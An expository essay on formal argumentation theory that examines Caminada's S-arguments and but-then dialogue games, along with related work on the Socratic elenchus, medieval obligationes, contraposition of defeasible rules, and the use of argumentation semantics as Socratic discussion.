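For example, let A be the certain fact that Guus's phone connected to the network from his mother's house. Normally, this means that Guus was there (B). But he normally switches his phone off when he visits his mother, so it would not have connected (¬A). The connection also shows that the battery was not empty (C).

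The table lists six ordinary arguments, numbered 1 to 6, and four S-arguments.

| No. | Statements in the argument | Borrowed | Defeated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | nothing |
| 2 | A, B | none | 7, 8 |
| 3 | A, C | none | nothing |
| 4 | A, B, ¬A | none | all ten |
| 5 | A, B, C | none | 7, 8 |
| 6 | A, B, ¬A, C | none | all ten |
| 7 | B, ¬A, A | B | 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| 8 | B, ¬A, A | B, A | 2, 4, 5, 6 |
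| 9 | ¬A, A | ¬A | nothing |
| 10 | ¬A, A | ¬A, A | nothing |

Without the S-arguments, only arguments 4 and 6 are defeated. Both conclude ¬A by a defeasible rule, and all six ordinary arguments contain the premise A, so all six defeat 4 and 6, which therefore also defeat themselves. The reverse does not hold, because no argument can rebut a premise. Caminada's printed list reverses many of these defeats, but the arguments he finally accepts are those that follow from his definitions. Nothing defeats arguments 1, 2, 3 and 5, so grounded semantics accepts A, B and C.

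This result is odd because the claim that Guus was at his mother's house is accepted, even though it is a reason to think his phone was off, and the phone was certainly on.

Arguments 7 and 8 express this objection. Both borrow B and derive ¬A, which contradicts A. Argument 7 takes A as a premise and argument 8 borrows it, but the outcome is the same. The contradiction is exactly as strong as B, so they and the arguments that contain B defeat each other. Arguments 9 and 10 are the kind of reply used against incoherent arguments. They defeat arguments 4 and 6, and no argument defeats 9 or 10.

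With the S-arguments included, grounded semantics accepts 1, 3, 9 and 10 in the first round, because they have no defeaters. In the second round, it cannot accept argument 2, because no accepted argument defeats 7 and 8. The same is true of argument 5. The procedure stops there. It has accepted A and C, that the phone connected and its battery was charged, but not B, so whether Guus was there remains open.

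O cannot attack A in the same way, by borrowing A and deriving B and then ¬A, because this argument fails the strength condition. A is a premise with the highest strength, and O's chain is only as strong as its defeasible rules.

The result for C is less secure. For simplicity, Caminada leaves logical inference steps out of this example. If we add them, his definitions appear to let O attack C as well. O borrows A and C and infers "A and C". O then derives B and ¬A from A, and ¬A implies that "A and C" is false. This contradiction depends on both A and C. C is the weaker of the two in P's argument, and it is no stronger than O's chain. The attack therefore ties with the argument for C, and grounded semantics no longer accepts C.

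But the battery has nothing to do with the conflict about Guus. O has brought in C only because it is weaker than A. The definitions contain no rule against borrowing more than is needed to reach a contradiction. Such a rule would block this attack, since A alone leads to a contradiction.

### Why the conclusions do not count

Arguments 9 and 10 create another difficulty, because grounded semantics accepts them and each contains both A and ¬A. If every statement in an accepted argument counted as an accepted conclusion, the system would accept a contradiction about Guus's phone.

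Caminada treats S-arguments only as counterarguments, which can stop other arguments from being accepted but do not establish anything themselves. It makes little sense to ask whether "the phone connected, and it did not" is justified on its own, because nobody claims it is true. He therefore counts a statement as justified only if it is the conclusion of an accepted argument without foreign commitments.

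This matches the commitment stores in the but-then dialogues, where O's store contained only statements about what P was committed to. It also doesn't disadvantage O, who can still present its own evidence, the missing record in the information system, as an ordinary argument that there is no customs declaration. That argument can be accepted or rejected like any other.

### Being forced to adopt the other side's claims

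Later work on structured argumentation approached the same concern differently. In *Preferences and Unrestricted Rebut* (2014), Caminada, Modgil and Oren described a discussion about a researcher called Bob. John says that Bob will attend conferences A and I this year because both have accepted papers of his. Mary replies that Bob cannot attend both because his £1000 budget allows only one foreign trip.

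Mary's reply is natural, but many systems cannot represent it. John infers "Bob will attend A" and "Bob will attend I" by defeasible rules, then combines them by a strict one. These systems use restricted rebut, which lets Mary attack only the conclusion of a defeasible rule, so she cannot attack the combined conclusion. She has to pick one conference and argue that Bob will attend it and therefore not the other. But she does not know which he will choose, and, as Caminada and colleagues put it, nobody should have to commit to things they have "insufficient reasons to believe in".

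Their solution is unrestricted rebut, which lets Mary attack any conclusion that depends on at least one defeasible rule, even if the last step was strict. They prove that the accepted conclusions then remain consistent and include everything that strictly follows from them. However, the proof covers only grounded semantics and assumes that the defeasible rules can all be ranked against one another. They cite a counterexample to consistency under preferred semantics, so a designer who wants to choose the semantics freely has to keep restricted rebut and accept its unnatural dialogues.

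An S-argument would also solve Mary's problem. She could borrow both of John's predictions without committing herself to either, combine them as he does, and show that the result conflicts with her own conclusion that Bob cannot attend both. This suggests that unrestricted rebut is not the only solution, though the 2014 paper does not discuss this possibility.

D'Agostino and Modgil call the difficulty the "foreign commitment problem" in *A Rational Account of Classical Logic Argumentation for Real-World Agents*. The name is confusing because Caminada uses "foreign commitment" for a statement that O borrows without endorsing it, whereas their problem is that a party has to endorse what it borrows.

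They study arguments in classical logic, where all the steps are strict and a party can attack only the other side's premises. Suppose one speaker says that Bob will attend A. The other answers that Bob will attend I and cannot attend both, so he will not attend A. To attack the premise that Bob will attend I, the first speaker has to argue from "Bob will attend A" and "Bob cannot attend both". The opponent introduced the second of these premises, but the first speaker is now committed to it and may have to defend it against anyone who challenges it.

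D'Agostino and Modgil avoid this by separating an argument's premises, which the speaker accepts as true, from its suppositions, which the speaker assumes for the sake of argument. The first speaker can keep "he will attend A" as a premise and suppose that Bob cannot attend both. Opponents can attack premises but not suppositions, and a speaker may suppose only what the other side has put forward as a premise. As in Caminada's system, only arguments without suppositions establish their conclusions.

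The distinction also provides a formal version of the Socratic objection. When a speaker asserts p, "if p, then q" and "if p, then not q", a critic can suppose all three and derive a contradiction. The critic's argument has no premises, so nobody can attack it. It plays the same role as the undefeated replies in Caminada's theorem. It attacks each of the three statements, and at least one of these attacks must succeed, because ranking every statement above the contradictory set they form would be incoherent.

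Earlier versions of classical logic argumentation usually checked in advance that each argument's premises were consistent. D'Agostino and Modgil object that this takes too much computation for agents with limited resources, and that in real discussions people discover an inconsistency when someone points it out. The older approach could also leave an incoherent speaker unrefuted. If the weakest of the three statements was p, the critic might have needed a separate argument for not-p, which meant assuming p, deriving both q and not-q, and then rejecting p. Critics who could not manage this more complicated proof might have been unable to refute the speaker, even after noticing that p leads to both q and not-q. In the new version, they can refute the speaker once they notice this contradiction.

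*Classical logic, argument and dialectic* (D'Agostino and Modgil, 2018) develops the point with a proof system that measures the depth of an argument. Agents can construct arguments up to a fixed depth in manageable time, and greater depth corresponds to greater reasoning ability. Mackenzie's restriction of "resolve" to immediate consequences had a similar purpose, but it set the same limit for everyone.

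The 2016 conference paper also deals with a problem like the one about the phone's battery. When a statement loses to a stronger opposing statement, a speaker can add an irrelevant premise to the argument for the losing one. The preference ordering may then fail to rank the enlarged argument below the stronger statement, so the enlarged argument can defeat that statement and defend the losing one. D'Agostino and Modgil therefore require that irrelevant premises never make an argument stronger. Caminada's strength condition seems to need a similar restriction on what O may borrow.

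Unlike Caminada's system, theirs has no defeasible rules, so a party that faces a contradiction has to give up a statement and cannot reply that the case is an exception. They planned to extend the distinction between premises and suppositions to a framework with defeasible rules, which a formal treatment of but-then would need.

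## What a forced inconsistency proves

A player whose store contains both tr and ¬tr has lost the but-then dialogue, but this doesn't settle whether the government will cut taxes next year. To draw a conclusion about taxes, we need to know which of the player's commitments is false, whether defeasible steps can safely be chained, and whether the rules involved allow this kind of refutation.

### Menexenus on friendship

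Plato's Socrates refutes people by getting them to agree to further statements until they contradict themselves. Scholars call this method the elenchus, from a Greek word for refutation. Caminada illustrates it with the *Lysis*, in which Socrates asks Menexenus who becomes the friend when one person loves another.

Menexenus first answers that both do, even if only one of them loves. Socrates reminds him that people sometimes love someone who hates them, and repeats the question. Menexenus now says that neither is a friend unless both love, and admits to a contradiction. He tries to keep the new answer, but it implies that nobody can be a friend of wine or wisdom, which love nobody in return. He therefore goes back to the view that whoever loves is the friend, and Socrates leads him to four statements:

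1. Whoever loves someone is that person's friend, even if the other does not return the love.
2. In the same way, whoever hates someone is that person's enemy.
3. Small children sometimes hate the parents who love them, for instance after a punishment.
4. Nobody can be a friend to an enemy.

By 1 and 3, the parents are the child's friends, and by 2 and 3, the child is the parents' enemy. The parents are therefore friends to an enemy, which 4 rules out. Menexenus gives up 1 and says the friend must be the one who is loved, but this leads to the same difficulty, and he no longer sees a way out.

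Caminada concludes that Menexenus can't rely on any of the statements that led him there. This goes too far if it means they are all false. At least one must be false, but 3 is plainly true. Menexenus could also have kept 1 and given up 4, since the parents of an angry child seem to be friends to someone who is, for the moment, their enemy.

### Vlastos's problem

*Socratic Philosophizing* (2012) describes the same difficulty in Plato's *Charmides*. Charmides proposes that sound-mindedness is restraint. Socrates gets him to agree that sound-mindedness is always a fine thing and that restraint is not always a fine thing. It follows that sound-mindedness is not restraint, and both speakers treat the proposal as refuted. But Charmides could have kept the proposal and said instead that restraint is always a fine thing.

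Gregory Vlastos, whose 1983 article shaped the modern debate, called this "the problem of the elenchus". Socrates claims to have proved a thesis false, but has shown only that it conflicts with premises for which nobody has given a reason. Vlastos's solution was to attribute two assumptions to Socrates:

- (A) Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
- (B) Socrates's own moral beliefs are consistent.

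Together, (A) and (B) imply that all of Socrates's moral beliefs are true. If he had a false one, then by (A) he would also have true beliefs that entailed its negation, and his beliefs would be inconsistent, contrary to (B). Socrates accepts the premises he uses against Charmides, so they must be true and the proposal must be false. If Charmides took back a premise, Socrates could find others among Charmides's beliefs that also entail that the proposal is false.

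The argument is valid, but its assumptions are hard to believe. Socrates's only evidence for them is that they have held up in his conversations so far. Richard Kraut objected that Socrates has a finite number of arguments, and so cannot seriously think he will find a new one every time someone rejects a premise. Kraut also believed Socrates's statement that moral questions perplexed him, which suggests that Socrates's beliefs were not wholly consistent. In his reply, Vlastos conceded that only one dialogue, the *Gorgias*, contains evidence for (A).

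Kraut saw no special problem, because every argument has premises that nobody has argued for, and Socrates simply chose plausible ones, such as that doing well and doing badly are opposites. *The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus* also makes the justification of the premises the central issue. If the speakers are justified in accepting them, they are justified in rejecting the thesis. Scholars have suggested that the premises may be justified because they are reputable opinions or because they have survived many earlier discussions. Santana suggests that they carry more weight because both speakers accept them, whereas only one accepts the thesis.

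An opponent who uses but-then without endorsing any of P's statements cannot use Santana's solution. While uncommitted, O can show that P's statements conflict, but O's own opinion adds no weight to any of them. To show which one is false, O has to take a position and defend it.

The tax relief dialogue is a special case because its path starts from the tax relief and ends in its denial. If the three rules were strict, they alone would refute the claim, since a statement that implies its own negation must be false. But the rules are defeasible, so P can still say that the tax relief will happen and that one of the three steps fails here.

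Other scholars think Socrates had a more modest aim. Hugh Benson argued that he wanted to expose inconsistent beliefs and so show that people lacked the knowledge they claimed to have. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socratic elenchus or refutation* similarly holds that people who knew their subject would not have contradicted themselves. On this reading, Socrates does not need to know which statement is false. Vlastos thought that Socrates had given up the elenchus by the time of the *Lysis*, where he both proposes and criticises the theses, so Caminada's example is not typical.

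In *Plato's Philosopher* (London Review of Books), Donald Davidson also granted that, logically, the elenchus only shows that statements are inconsistent. But he thought Plato eventually regained confidence in it as a way to reach truth through consistency. This can work only if people already have enough true beliefs to guide how they resolve inconsistencies, because consistent beliefs can still be false.

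### Defending a falsehood without contradiction

In the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, students of logic practised defending false statements consistently. The exercise was called an obligatio, because the respondent accepted a duty at the start. In the most common kind, *positio*, the opponent posits a statement, usually one that both know to be false, and the respondent agrees to concede it whenever it comes up. The opponent then proposes further statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* sets out Walter Burley's rules for answering them:

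- The respondent concedes a statement that follows from the posited one together with his earlier answers.
- He denies a statement that conflicts with them.
- He answers any other statement according to what he knows, and says "I doubt it" if he does not know.

In the encyclopedia's example, the opponent posits that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania. He then proposes that Atlanta is south of the Mason-Dixon Line. The respondent concedes this because it is true and unrelated to the posited statement. When the opponent proposes that the capital of Pennsylvania is south of the line, the respondent has to concede this too, because it follows from the first two statements.

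If the opponent proposes the same two statements in the opposite order, the respondent has to deny both. He first denies that the capital of Pennsylvania is south of the line, because the real capital is north of it and nothing yet commits him to saying otherwise. It then follows that Atlanta is not south of the line either, so he has to deny that it is, although he knows it is true. Each set of answers is consistent on its own, even though the two sets contradict each other.

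The opponent can even make the respondent concede any statement that is consistent with the posited falsehood. Suppose the posited falsehood is that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the opponent wants the respondent to concede that people live on the moon. He first proposes, "Either Atlanta is not the capital of Pennsylvania, or people live on the moon." The respondent has to concede this because the first half is true. Together with the posited falsehood, it implies that people live on the moon, so he has to concede that next.

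A respondent who follows Burley's rules never has to concede an inconsistent set of statements, provided that the posited statement is possible. He can therefore lose only through a mistake in logic. Suppose the posited statement is that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania, which everyone knows is false. If he contradicts himself, this shows only that he has answered badly, and if he stays consistent, this is no evidence that the statement is true.

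In this respect, but-then dialogues are closer to obligationes than to the elenchus. Vlastos's Socrates insists that people state their own beliefs, but a player in a commitment game may defend a view they do not hold. A careful liar could answer every but-then move consistently, while an honest person with a poor memory might soon contradict themselves.

### How a true claim can lead to a contradiction

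An honest person can also be led into contradiction without forgetting anything. In a well-known example that Caminada takes from Judea Pearl, students are usually adults and adults are usually employed, but it does not follow that students are usually employed. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 adults.

| | Employed | Not employed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Others | 900 | 50 | 950 |
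| All adults | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

Of these adults, 90.5% have a job, but 90% of the students among them do not. Suppose Anna is one of the 45 students without a job, and P correctly says that she is a student (st). Let ad stand for "Anna is an adult" and em for "Anna is employed".

| Turn | Move | P's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P: claim st | st |
| 2 | O: but-then st ⇒ ad | st |
| 3 | P: concede ad | st, ad |
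| 4 | O: but-then ad ⇒ em | st, ad |
| 5 | P: concede em | st, ad, em |
| 6 | O: but-then st ⇒ ¬em | st, ad, em |
| 7 | P: concede ¬em | st, ad, em, ¬em |

In this group, O's three rules hold for 100%, 90.5% and 90% of the people they cover. O used only reliable rules and P began with a true statement, yet P contradicted itself. P's only mistake was to concede em at turn 5.

P could have avoided the inconsistency with the undercutter ¬[ad ⇒ em] and the reason st ⇒ ¬[ad ⇒ em]. Most adults have jobs, but for a student, being an adult is no indication of having one. P would not have had to say at that point whether Anna works. When O then pointed out that students usually have no job, P could have conceded this without conflict.

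A speaker who has never seen the figures for students does not have this defence. The rule about adults applies unless P gives an exception, so P has to concede something that is false for nine students out of ten. The concession is unfortunate but not unreasonable, because P is using the best information P has. If O stopped after turn 5, P's store would be consistent, and nothing in it would reveal the error.

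O's next move is to tell P that students usually have no job, so P can see why the general rule about adults does not apply to Anna. The sensible repair is to take back em and keep st, so a fair game has to let P retract a concession at this point. A judge who instead ruled that P's opening claim was refuted would reject a true statement without good reason. The example also counts against the idea that people who contradict themselves do not know what they are talking about. P may know perfectly well that Anna is a student, perhaps because P teaches her.

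The weakest-step rule in Caminada's system would give em a strength of 0.905 when O derives it from st through ad, although em is true of only 10% of students. The rule avoids this error only if someone points out the exception.

We can infer little about students from the general figure because they are such a small group. Only 95 of the adults have no job, so at least 405 of any 500 adults (81%) must have one, but a group of 50 could all be jobless. Reading "usually" as "nearly always" would not help, because even if 99.9% of adults had jobs, a small enough group could consist entirely of exceptions. Caminada shows this with ε-semantics, a theory that counts a conclusion as valid only if we can make it as probable as we like by making the rules reliable enough.

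Caminada describes another approach, maximum entropy, which chooses the most evenly spread distribution that fits what we know. If we knew only that 50 of the adults are students and 905 have jobs, we would assume that jobs are as common among students as among everyone else, and expect about 45 students to be employed, when only 5 are. Once we add the rule that students usually have no job, the method stops making this inference. So it seems right to treat chaining as a default that further information can block, which is another reason not to let a but-then move bind P automatically.

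### Reasonable commitments that cannot all be true

P made an identifiable mistake about Anna. In other cases, people can have good reasons for each of their commitments and still be inconsistent. David Makinson described the best-known example, the preface paradox, in 1965. Someone who has written a long book has checked every statement in it and believes each one. But they also know that long books nearly always contain errors, so they write in the preface that this one surely does too. The statements in the book and the one in the preface cannot all be true.

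The author is being reasonable. Suppose the book contains 100 statements, each with a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance of at least one error, even though each statement is almost certainly correct.

In a but-then dialogue, a critic could get the author to commit to each statement in turn and then ask about the preface. The author would lose, but should not withdraw anything. Withdrawing a statement at random would most likely remove a true one, and withdrawing the preface would be dishonest.

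We can use the same figures to calculate how much an inconsistency counts against each statement involved. If the critic proves that the 100 statements cannot all be true, the chance that any particular one is false rises from 1% to 0.01 ÷ 0.63, or about 1.6%. If the critic shows instead that two such statements cannot both be true, the chance for each rises from 1% to about 50%. The fewer statements a contradiction involves, the more it counts against each of them, so an opponent who wants to discredit a particular claim should look for a short path that uses few other commitments.

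Roger Swyneshed's rival rules for obligationes have a similar consequence. Under them, the respondent checks each proposal against the posited statement but not against his earlier answers. Suppose the respondent is sitting in Oxford, and the opponent posits, "You are in Rome or you are running." The respondent must concede this statement when the opponent proposes it. He must also concede "You are not in Rome" and "You are not running", because both are true and neither alone conflicts with the posited statement. The three concessions are jointly inconsistent, but each is correct under the rules, and Swyneshed accepted this result.

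The parallel is not exact, because the respondent's inconsistency comes from a statement he knows to be false, and the author's does not. But in both cases, the inconsistency does not show that the person answered some question badly.

### Reading rules backwards

Whether a forced contradiction counts against P's claim also depends on the rules O uses. Suppose O argues against a on the grounds that b is false, and that b would normally be true if a were. This resembles contraposition, the step from a ⇒ b to ¬b ⇒ ¬a, which many logicians reject for defeasible rules.

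Caminada's thesis compares S-arguments with contraposition by adding each separately to the same basic system. The rules in these examples have equal strength, and the table lists the statements that each version accepts.

| Certain facts | Rules | Neither added | With S-arguments | With contraposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ¬C | A ⇒ B, B ⇒ C | A, B, ¬C | A, ¬C | A, ¬C |
| ¬C | A ⇒ B, B ⇒ C | ¬C | ¬C | ¬A, ¬B, ¬C |
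| A, ¬D | A ⇒ B, ¬C ⇒ ¬B, C ⇒ D | A, B, ¬D | A, B, ¬D | A, ¬D |
| A | A ⇒ B, B ⇒ C, C ⇒ D, D ⇒ ¬B | A, B, C, D | A | A, B |

Contraposition and S-arguments give the same results in the top row. In the next row, someone knows only that C is false, and contraposition yields two new conclusions, ¬B and ¬A. S-arguments yield none, since they can only attack what someone else has argued for. This fits Caminada's description of the elenchus as destructive, meant to remove a pretence of knowledge rather than to discover new facts. The third example shows that contraposition can also block a conclusion that S-arguments do not block.

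The bottom row has the structure of the tax relief example, with A for the politicians' promise, B for the tax relief, C for the deficit and D for the fine. Even with contraposition, the system still accepts the tax relief. The reversed rules lead from the relief to no fine, then to no deficit, and finally to no relief. But this argument also has to start from the relief, so it defeats itself like the original one. In the shipment example, reversing a rule works because O knows independently that the record is missing.

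Contraposition also cannot replace an S-argument that ends in an undercutter, as in the example of the football match and the extra police. An S-argument therefore does more than contrapose a rule indirectly, but it can fail for the same reasons as contraposition.

### The bearded sailor

Caminada gives an example in which an S-argument goes wrong. Captain Nemo is a sailor, and sailors are usually men, so P concludes that Nemo is a man. O replies that men usually have no beard and that Nemo has one. If all the rules are equally strong, O's reply stops the system from accepting that Nemo is a man, which is an absurd result.

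This is another form of the earlier counterexample to contraposition, about men and beards. Suppose that 100 of 500 men and none of 500 women have a beard. The rule that men usually have no beard holds for 80% of men, but everyone who has a beard is a man. Similarly, people who buy a lottery ticket usually win nothing, but it would be wrong to infer that a winner probably bought no ticket.

Caminada replies in *On the Issue of Contraposition of Defeasible Rules* that such examples depend on background knowledge that the rules leave out, in this case that women have no beards. The counterexample to chaining also depends on unstated knowledge about students. He concludes that anyone who rejects contraposition because of the beards should also reject chaining because of the students. Most formal systems accept one and reject the other, which he suspects is mainly habit. Under maximum entropy,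 both hold by default and fail once we state the relevant information.

This is a fair point about consistency, but it does not help O in an actual dialogue, where much of the background remains unstated. Caminada more usefully remarks that in the bad examples, the conclusion of the rule holds in spite of its condition. Being a man does not help explain why someone has no beard. In the figures above, 90% of all people have no beard but only 80% of men, so learning that someone is a man makes a beard more likely. Caminada advises against using either contraposition or S-arguments with such rules.

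Probability theory supports the advice. If a makes b more likely, then ¬b always makes ¬a more likely, though not necessarily likely enough to believe. If a makes b less likely, then ¬b is evidence for a, and O's objection supports P's claim. For example, being a man makes having no beard less likely, so Nemo's beard is good evidence that he is a man.

More recently, Crupi, Dalmonte and Iacona (2024) defended contraposition in *Non-Monotonicity and Contraposition*. If "Sophie is French" is a reason to think that she can read French, then "Sophie cannot read French" is a reason to think that she is not French. They base their defence on the idea that a reason is in some sense incompatible with the denial of its conclusion, and incompatibility works in both directions.

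They also discuss a formal objection to contraposition, which we can illustrate with birds:

1. From "it is a bird", infer "it flies".
2. By contraposition, from "it does not fly", infer "it is not a bird".
3. By weakening the conclusion, from "it does not fly", infer "it is not a bird, or it is not a penguin".
4. By contraposition again, from "it is a bird and a penguin", infer "it flies".

Since the same steps would work for any exception, the rule about birds would no longer have exceptions. Most logicians therefore give up contraposition. Crupi and colleagues give up step 3 instead, arguing that a reason for a statement is not always a reason for a weaker one. If we treat contraposition as a default, as Caminada proposes, we can keep step 3 and let our knowledge about penguins block step 4. This seems simpler for someone who wants to use S-arguments, because the other party can then object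 to a particular backward step in the same way as to a forward one.

### Finding facts and making them

The rules so far have described how things usually are. Caminada calls reasoning with such rules epistemic, because its purpose is to find out what is true. He defends S-arguments for this kind of reasoning, and Pollock's radiocarbon dating example shows how they work.

Suppose P says that a wooden bowl is 2,000 years old because an archaeologist found it in a layer from that period. O replies that it would then contain about 79% of its original carbon-14, but the laboratory found 95%. Because the bowl's carbon-14 content depends on its age, the measurement counts against P's claim even if O doesn't know how old the bowl is. P can answer with an exception, for example that newer material contaminated the sample. If P has no such answer, it is reasonable to doubt that the bowl is 2,000 years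 old.

In constitutive reasoning, a rule makes something the case. Caminada borrows an example from Prakken in which a professor is snoring loudly in the university library. The library's regulations contain three rules:

- Snoring is misbehaviour.
- The staff may remove people who misbehave.
- The staff may not remove professors.

P says that the professor is misbehaving. O replies that the staff would then be allowed to remove him, but that they are not, because he is a professor. This reply has the same form as the objection about the bowl, but it is a poor reason to deny that he is misbehaving. Caminada adds a rule that anyone who misbehaves must pay a fine of ten euros, with no exemption for professors. It seems clear that the professor owes the money, even though nobody may remove him.

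Caminada explains the difference with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down everything he puts in his trolley. If both lists include butter but the trolley does not, the detective's list is wrong, whereas the shopping list is fine and the man has made a mistake. Rules about carbon-14 are like the detective's list because they have to fit the facts, while library regulations are more like the shopping list because they determine what counts as misbehaviour.

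The bowl has a true age, which an argument may or may not reach. What counts as misbehaviour in the library depends only on the regulations and their proper application. The professor's immunity is no evidence about whether he snored or whether snoring is misbehaviour.

The distinction has some independent support. *Constitutive Rules And Rules Of Inference* (1998) separates rules of the first kind from rules that tell us what we are justified in believing, given our other beliefs. *Outline of a Theory of Reasons* (Crupi and Iacona, 2022) treats the contraposition of reasons as one of the puzzles a theory should solve, and limits its account to epistemic reasons.

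P could protect the claim about misbehaviour by answering that professors are an exception to the rule about removal, just as students are an exception to the rule about employment. But the library example would still need a separate kind of reasoning, because the regulations may not give either rule priority. In that case, according to Caminada, neither rule about removal applies, while the misbehaviour and the fine remain. In a dispute about the bowl, by contrast, two equally strong and conflicting reasons would be grounds for doubting the claim that led to them.

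The contradiction does show that the library's regulations conflict. Whoever drafted them should decide whether the staff may remove professors. In this case, the inconsistency counts against the rules, not P's description of the professor.

Caminada's other example shows that we cannot sort whole disputes into epistemic and constitutive ones. An artillery soldier has orders to fire at a military installation. He sees movements that probably mean there are people close to the target, and if so, he ought not to fire. He now has a duty to fire and a duty not to. An S-argument could use this conflict to cast doubt on whether there are people near the target, which would be absurd, as Caminada says of contraposition. Yet the inference from the movements to the people is an ordinary epistemic one, and someone who knew that a herd of cows was grazing there could rightly argue against it. We therefore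 have to classify each rule separately, by whether it describes a fact or creates a duty.

The example also complicates Caminada's suggestion that but-then is most appropriate between two lawyers who share the principles of their jurisdiction. Many of these principles are constitutive, so a conflict between their consequences does not prove that the lawyer who accepted them was wrong about the original point.

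Lawyers sometimes argue backwards from consequences. If a park bans vehicles, someone might argue that "vehicle" cannot include prams, because the ban would then keep out the families the city built the park for. This seems a sensible argument about what the rule means, and Caminada can allow for it. He claims only that contraposition and S-arguments are not valid by default in constitutive reasoning, and that a community may adopt them.

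Reasoning about legal evidence combines both kinds. A court tries to find out what happened, but the law also determines what counts as proof. In Dutch criminal law, for example, one witness's testimony is not enough to convict. Suppose P says that a man committed a theft, and O replies that in that case the court would have convicted him, but it acquitted him. If a second witness had contradicted the first, the acquittal would be some evidence of his innocence. If there was only one witness and no other evidence, P can answer that the court had to acquit him whether or not he was guilty.

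## Dialogue games that the questioner wins by contradiction

A game can count a contradiction as a win for O, even though it does not prove that P's opening claim is false, provided the rules define exactly how O may bring the contradiction about. The but-then dialogues leave several of these rules undefined, and Caminada describes his treatment as a first sketch.

### What a complete protocol needs

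Anyone who wanted to program two agents to hold the tax relief dialogue would have to settle at least five things:

- Turn order: Caminada's players alternate, but O makes two moves in its last turn of the third tax relief dialogue. The rules would have to say when a party may do this.
- Legal replies: in the examples, P answers a but-then move by conceding or by pleading an exception. The rules would have to say whether P may also take back an earlier statement or reject O's rule altogether.
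- Ending: a ban on repeating moves is not enough, because a claim has endless consequences and O can always think of another one.
- Winning: O wins if P's store contains a statement and its denial. Caminada also mentions a weaker kind of refutation, in which O makes P undercut a rule that P used earlier. The rules would have to say whether this is enough, and what P has to do to win.
- Relevance: the rules should stop O from wasting time on consequences that lead nowhere.

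A designer can settle most of these by choosing a rule. Relevance is harder to settle, because the value of a but-then move may depend on moves O has not made yet.

### Questions whose point comes later

Joseph Fulda encountered this problem in a 2000 article on cross-examination, which Caminada discusses. A cross-examiner tries to discredit testimony by leading the witness to contradict either the testimony itself or something that follows from it. Because the contradiction can be indirect, the path to it can be long and the early questions can look pointless.

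In one example, a prosecutor asked an alibi witness, "Are you a student?" The witness's education had nothing to do with the suspect's whereabouts, and the question made sense only two questions later, when the prosecutor pointed out that students are away during the summer holiday. A judge who ruled on each question as it came might have stopped the prosecutor at the start.

But-then moves raise the same difficulty. At turn 2 of the tax relief dialogue, O brings up a budget deficit, which by itself is no objection to the prediction of tax relief. A test of each move in isolation would therefore reject a good line of argument. Allowing every consequence of P's commitments, however, would be too lenient. O could then say that tax relief means more spending, more spending means more new cars, and more cars mean longer traffic jams. Each step follows from the one before, but P can concede them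 all without trouble.

Fulda concluded that we can distinguish a pertinent cross-examination from a pointless one only by considering the later questions. In court, if the other side objects, the lawyer may have to explain privately to the judge where the questions are going. Caminada suggests that a dialogue game could copy this by having O disclose its planned line of but-then moves to a third party, who would decide whether each step is still relevant. He leaves the details open.

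The third party would have little to do in a simple case like the tax relief example. O would submit the rules tr ⇒ bd, bd ⇒ fb and fb ⇒ ¬tr. Without needing an opinion about taxes, the judge would check that P is committed to tr, that each later step starts from something P will have conceded by then, and that the last step ends in the denial of something P has said.

O needs to hide the plan from P, who could otherwise refuse to concede the deficit just to avoid the fine. S-arguments solve the relevance problem in the opposite way, by having O state the whole chain at once. Everybody can then see its point, but P can also look for its weakest step before conceding anything.

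The proposal has two weaknesses. First, a plan depends on the answers, so if the witness turns out not to be a student, the prosecutor needs another plan. The judge would have to accept plans with branches or let O revise them, and a stubborn O could keep submitting new plans forever. Second, a plan can reach a contradiction through silly rules. If the judge checks only that the steps connect, O can waste time with such plans, but if the judge also assesses the rules, the judge takes over part of P's defence.

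### The Socratic game

A complete game is easier to design if the parties know from the start which arguments exist and which attack which. Dung's 1995 theory assumes this. It represents arguments as points in a diagram, regardless of what they are about, with an arrow from each argument to every argument it attacks. The aim is to work out which arguments someone could reasonably accept together.

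Under preferred semantics, the rule behind Pollock's later system, a set of arguments is admissible if it contains no conflicts and counterattacks every outside argument that attacks it. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. With finitely many arguments, every admissible set is part of some preferred extension, so we can show that an argument belongs to a preferred extension by finding one admissible set that contains it.

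In *Preferred Semantics as Socratic Discussion*, Caminada turned this search into a discussion between M and S, named after Menexenus and Socrates. M has the role of P, and S has the role of O. Caminada, Dvořák and Vesic later expanded the paper under the same title.

P claims to have a reasonable position in which a certain argument is "in", meaning that P accepts it. The position is reasonable if, whenever an argument is in, all its attackers are "out", meaning that P rejects them, and whenever an argument is out, at least one of its attackers is in. P need not have an opinion about every argument. Prakken uses the same two labels for moves in a dialogue, but here they apply to arguments.

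The players take turns under these rules:

1. P opens by saying that the disputed argument is in.
2. O names an attacker of any argument that P has called in, says that this attacker must then be out, and asks on what grounds.
3. P answers by naming an argument that attacks the one O has just named, and says that it is in.
4. O may not repeat a move, but P may, because the same answer can settle several questions.
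5. O wins if the players have called the same argument both in and out, or if P cannot answer. P wins if O has no questions left.

O's move is a special case of but-then. O claims that P, having accepted one argument, is implicitly committed to rejecting another. In the tax relief dialogue P could avoid such a commitment by pleading an exception, but nobody can reasonably accept both an argument and its attacker. The rule O relies on is strict, so P is committed immediately, without a separate move to concede. P's store therefore consists of everything either player has said.

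### A game that P wins and a game that O wins

The red object provides a chain of three arguments:

- A: John says that the object looks red, so it is red.
- B: Suzy says that a red light is shining on it, so its appearance is no sign of its colour.
- C: Suzy was never in the room, so her word is no evidence about the lighting.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. P begins with in(A). O replies that B must then be out, and asks why. P answers with in(C). Nothing attacks C, and O has already asked about A's only attacker, so O has no move left and P wins.

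In one game that O wins, three witnesses accuse one another. Ben says that Ann is unreliable, Carl says that Ben is unreliable, and Ann says that Carl is unreliable. Each statement attacks the testimony of the person it is about, so the attacks form a cycle. P claims that Ann's testimony is in. O replies that Ben's must then be out, and asks why. P's only possible answer is that Carl's is in. O replies that Ann's must then be out, because she attacks Carl, and this contradicts P's first claim. By symmetry, P would also lose by starting with Ben or Carl.

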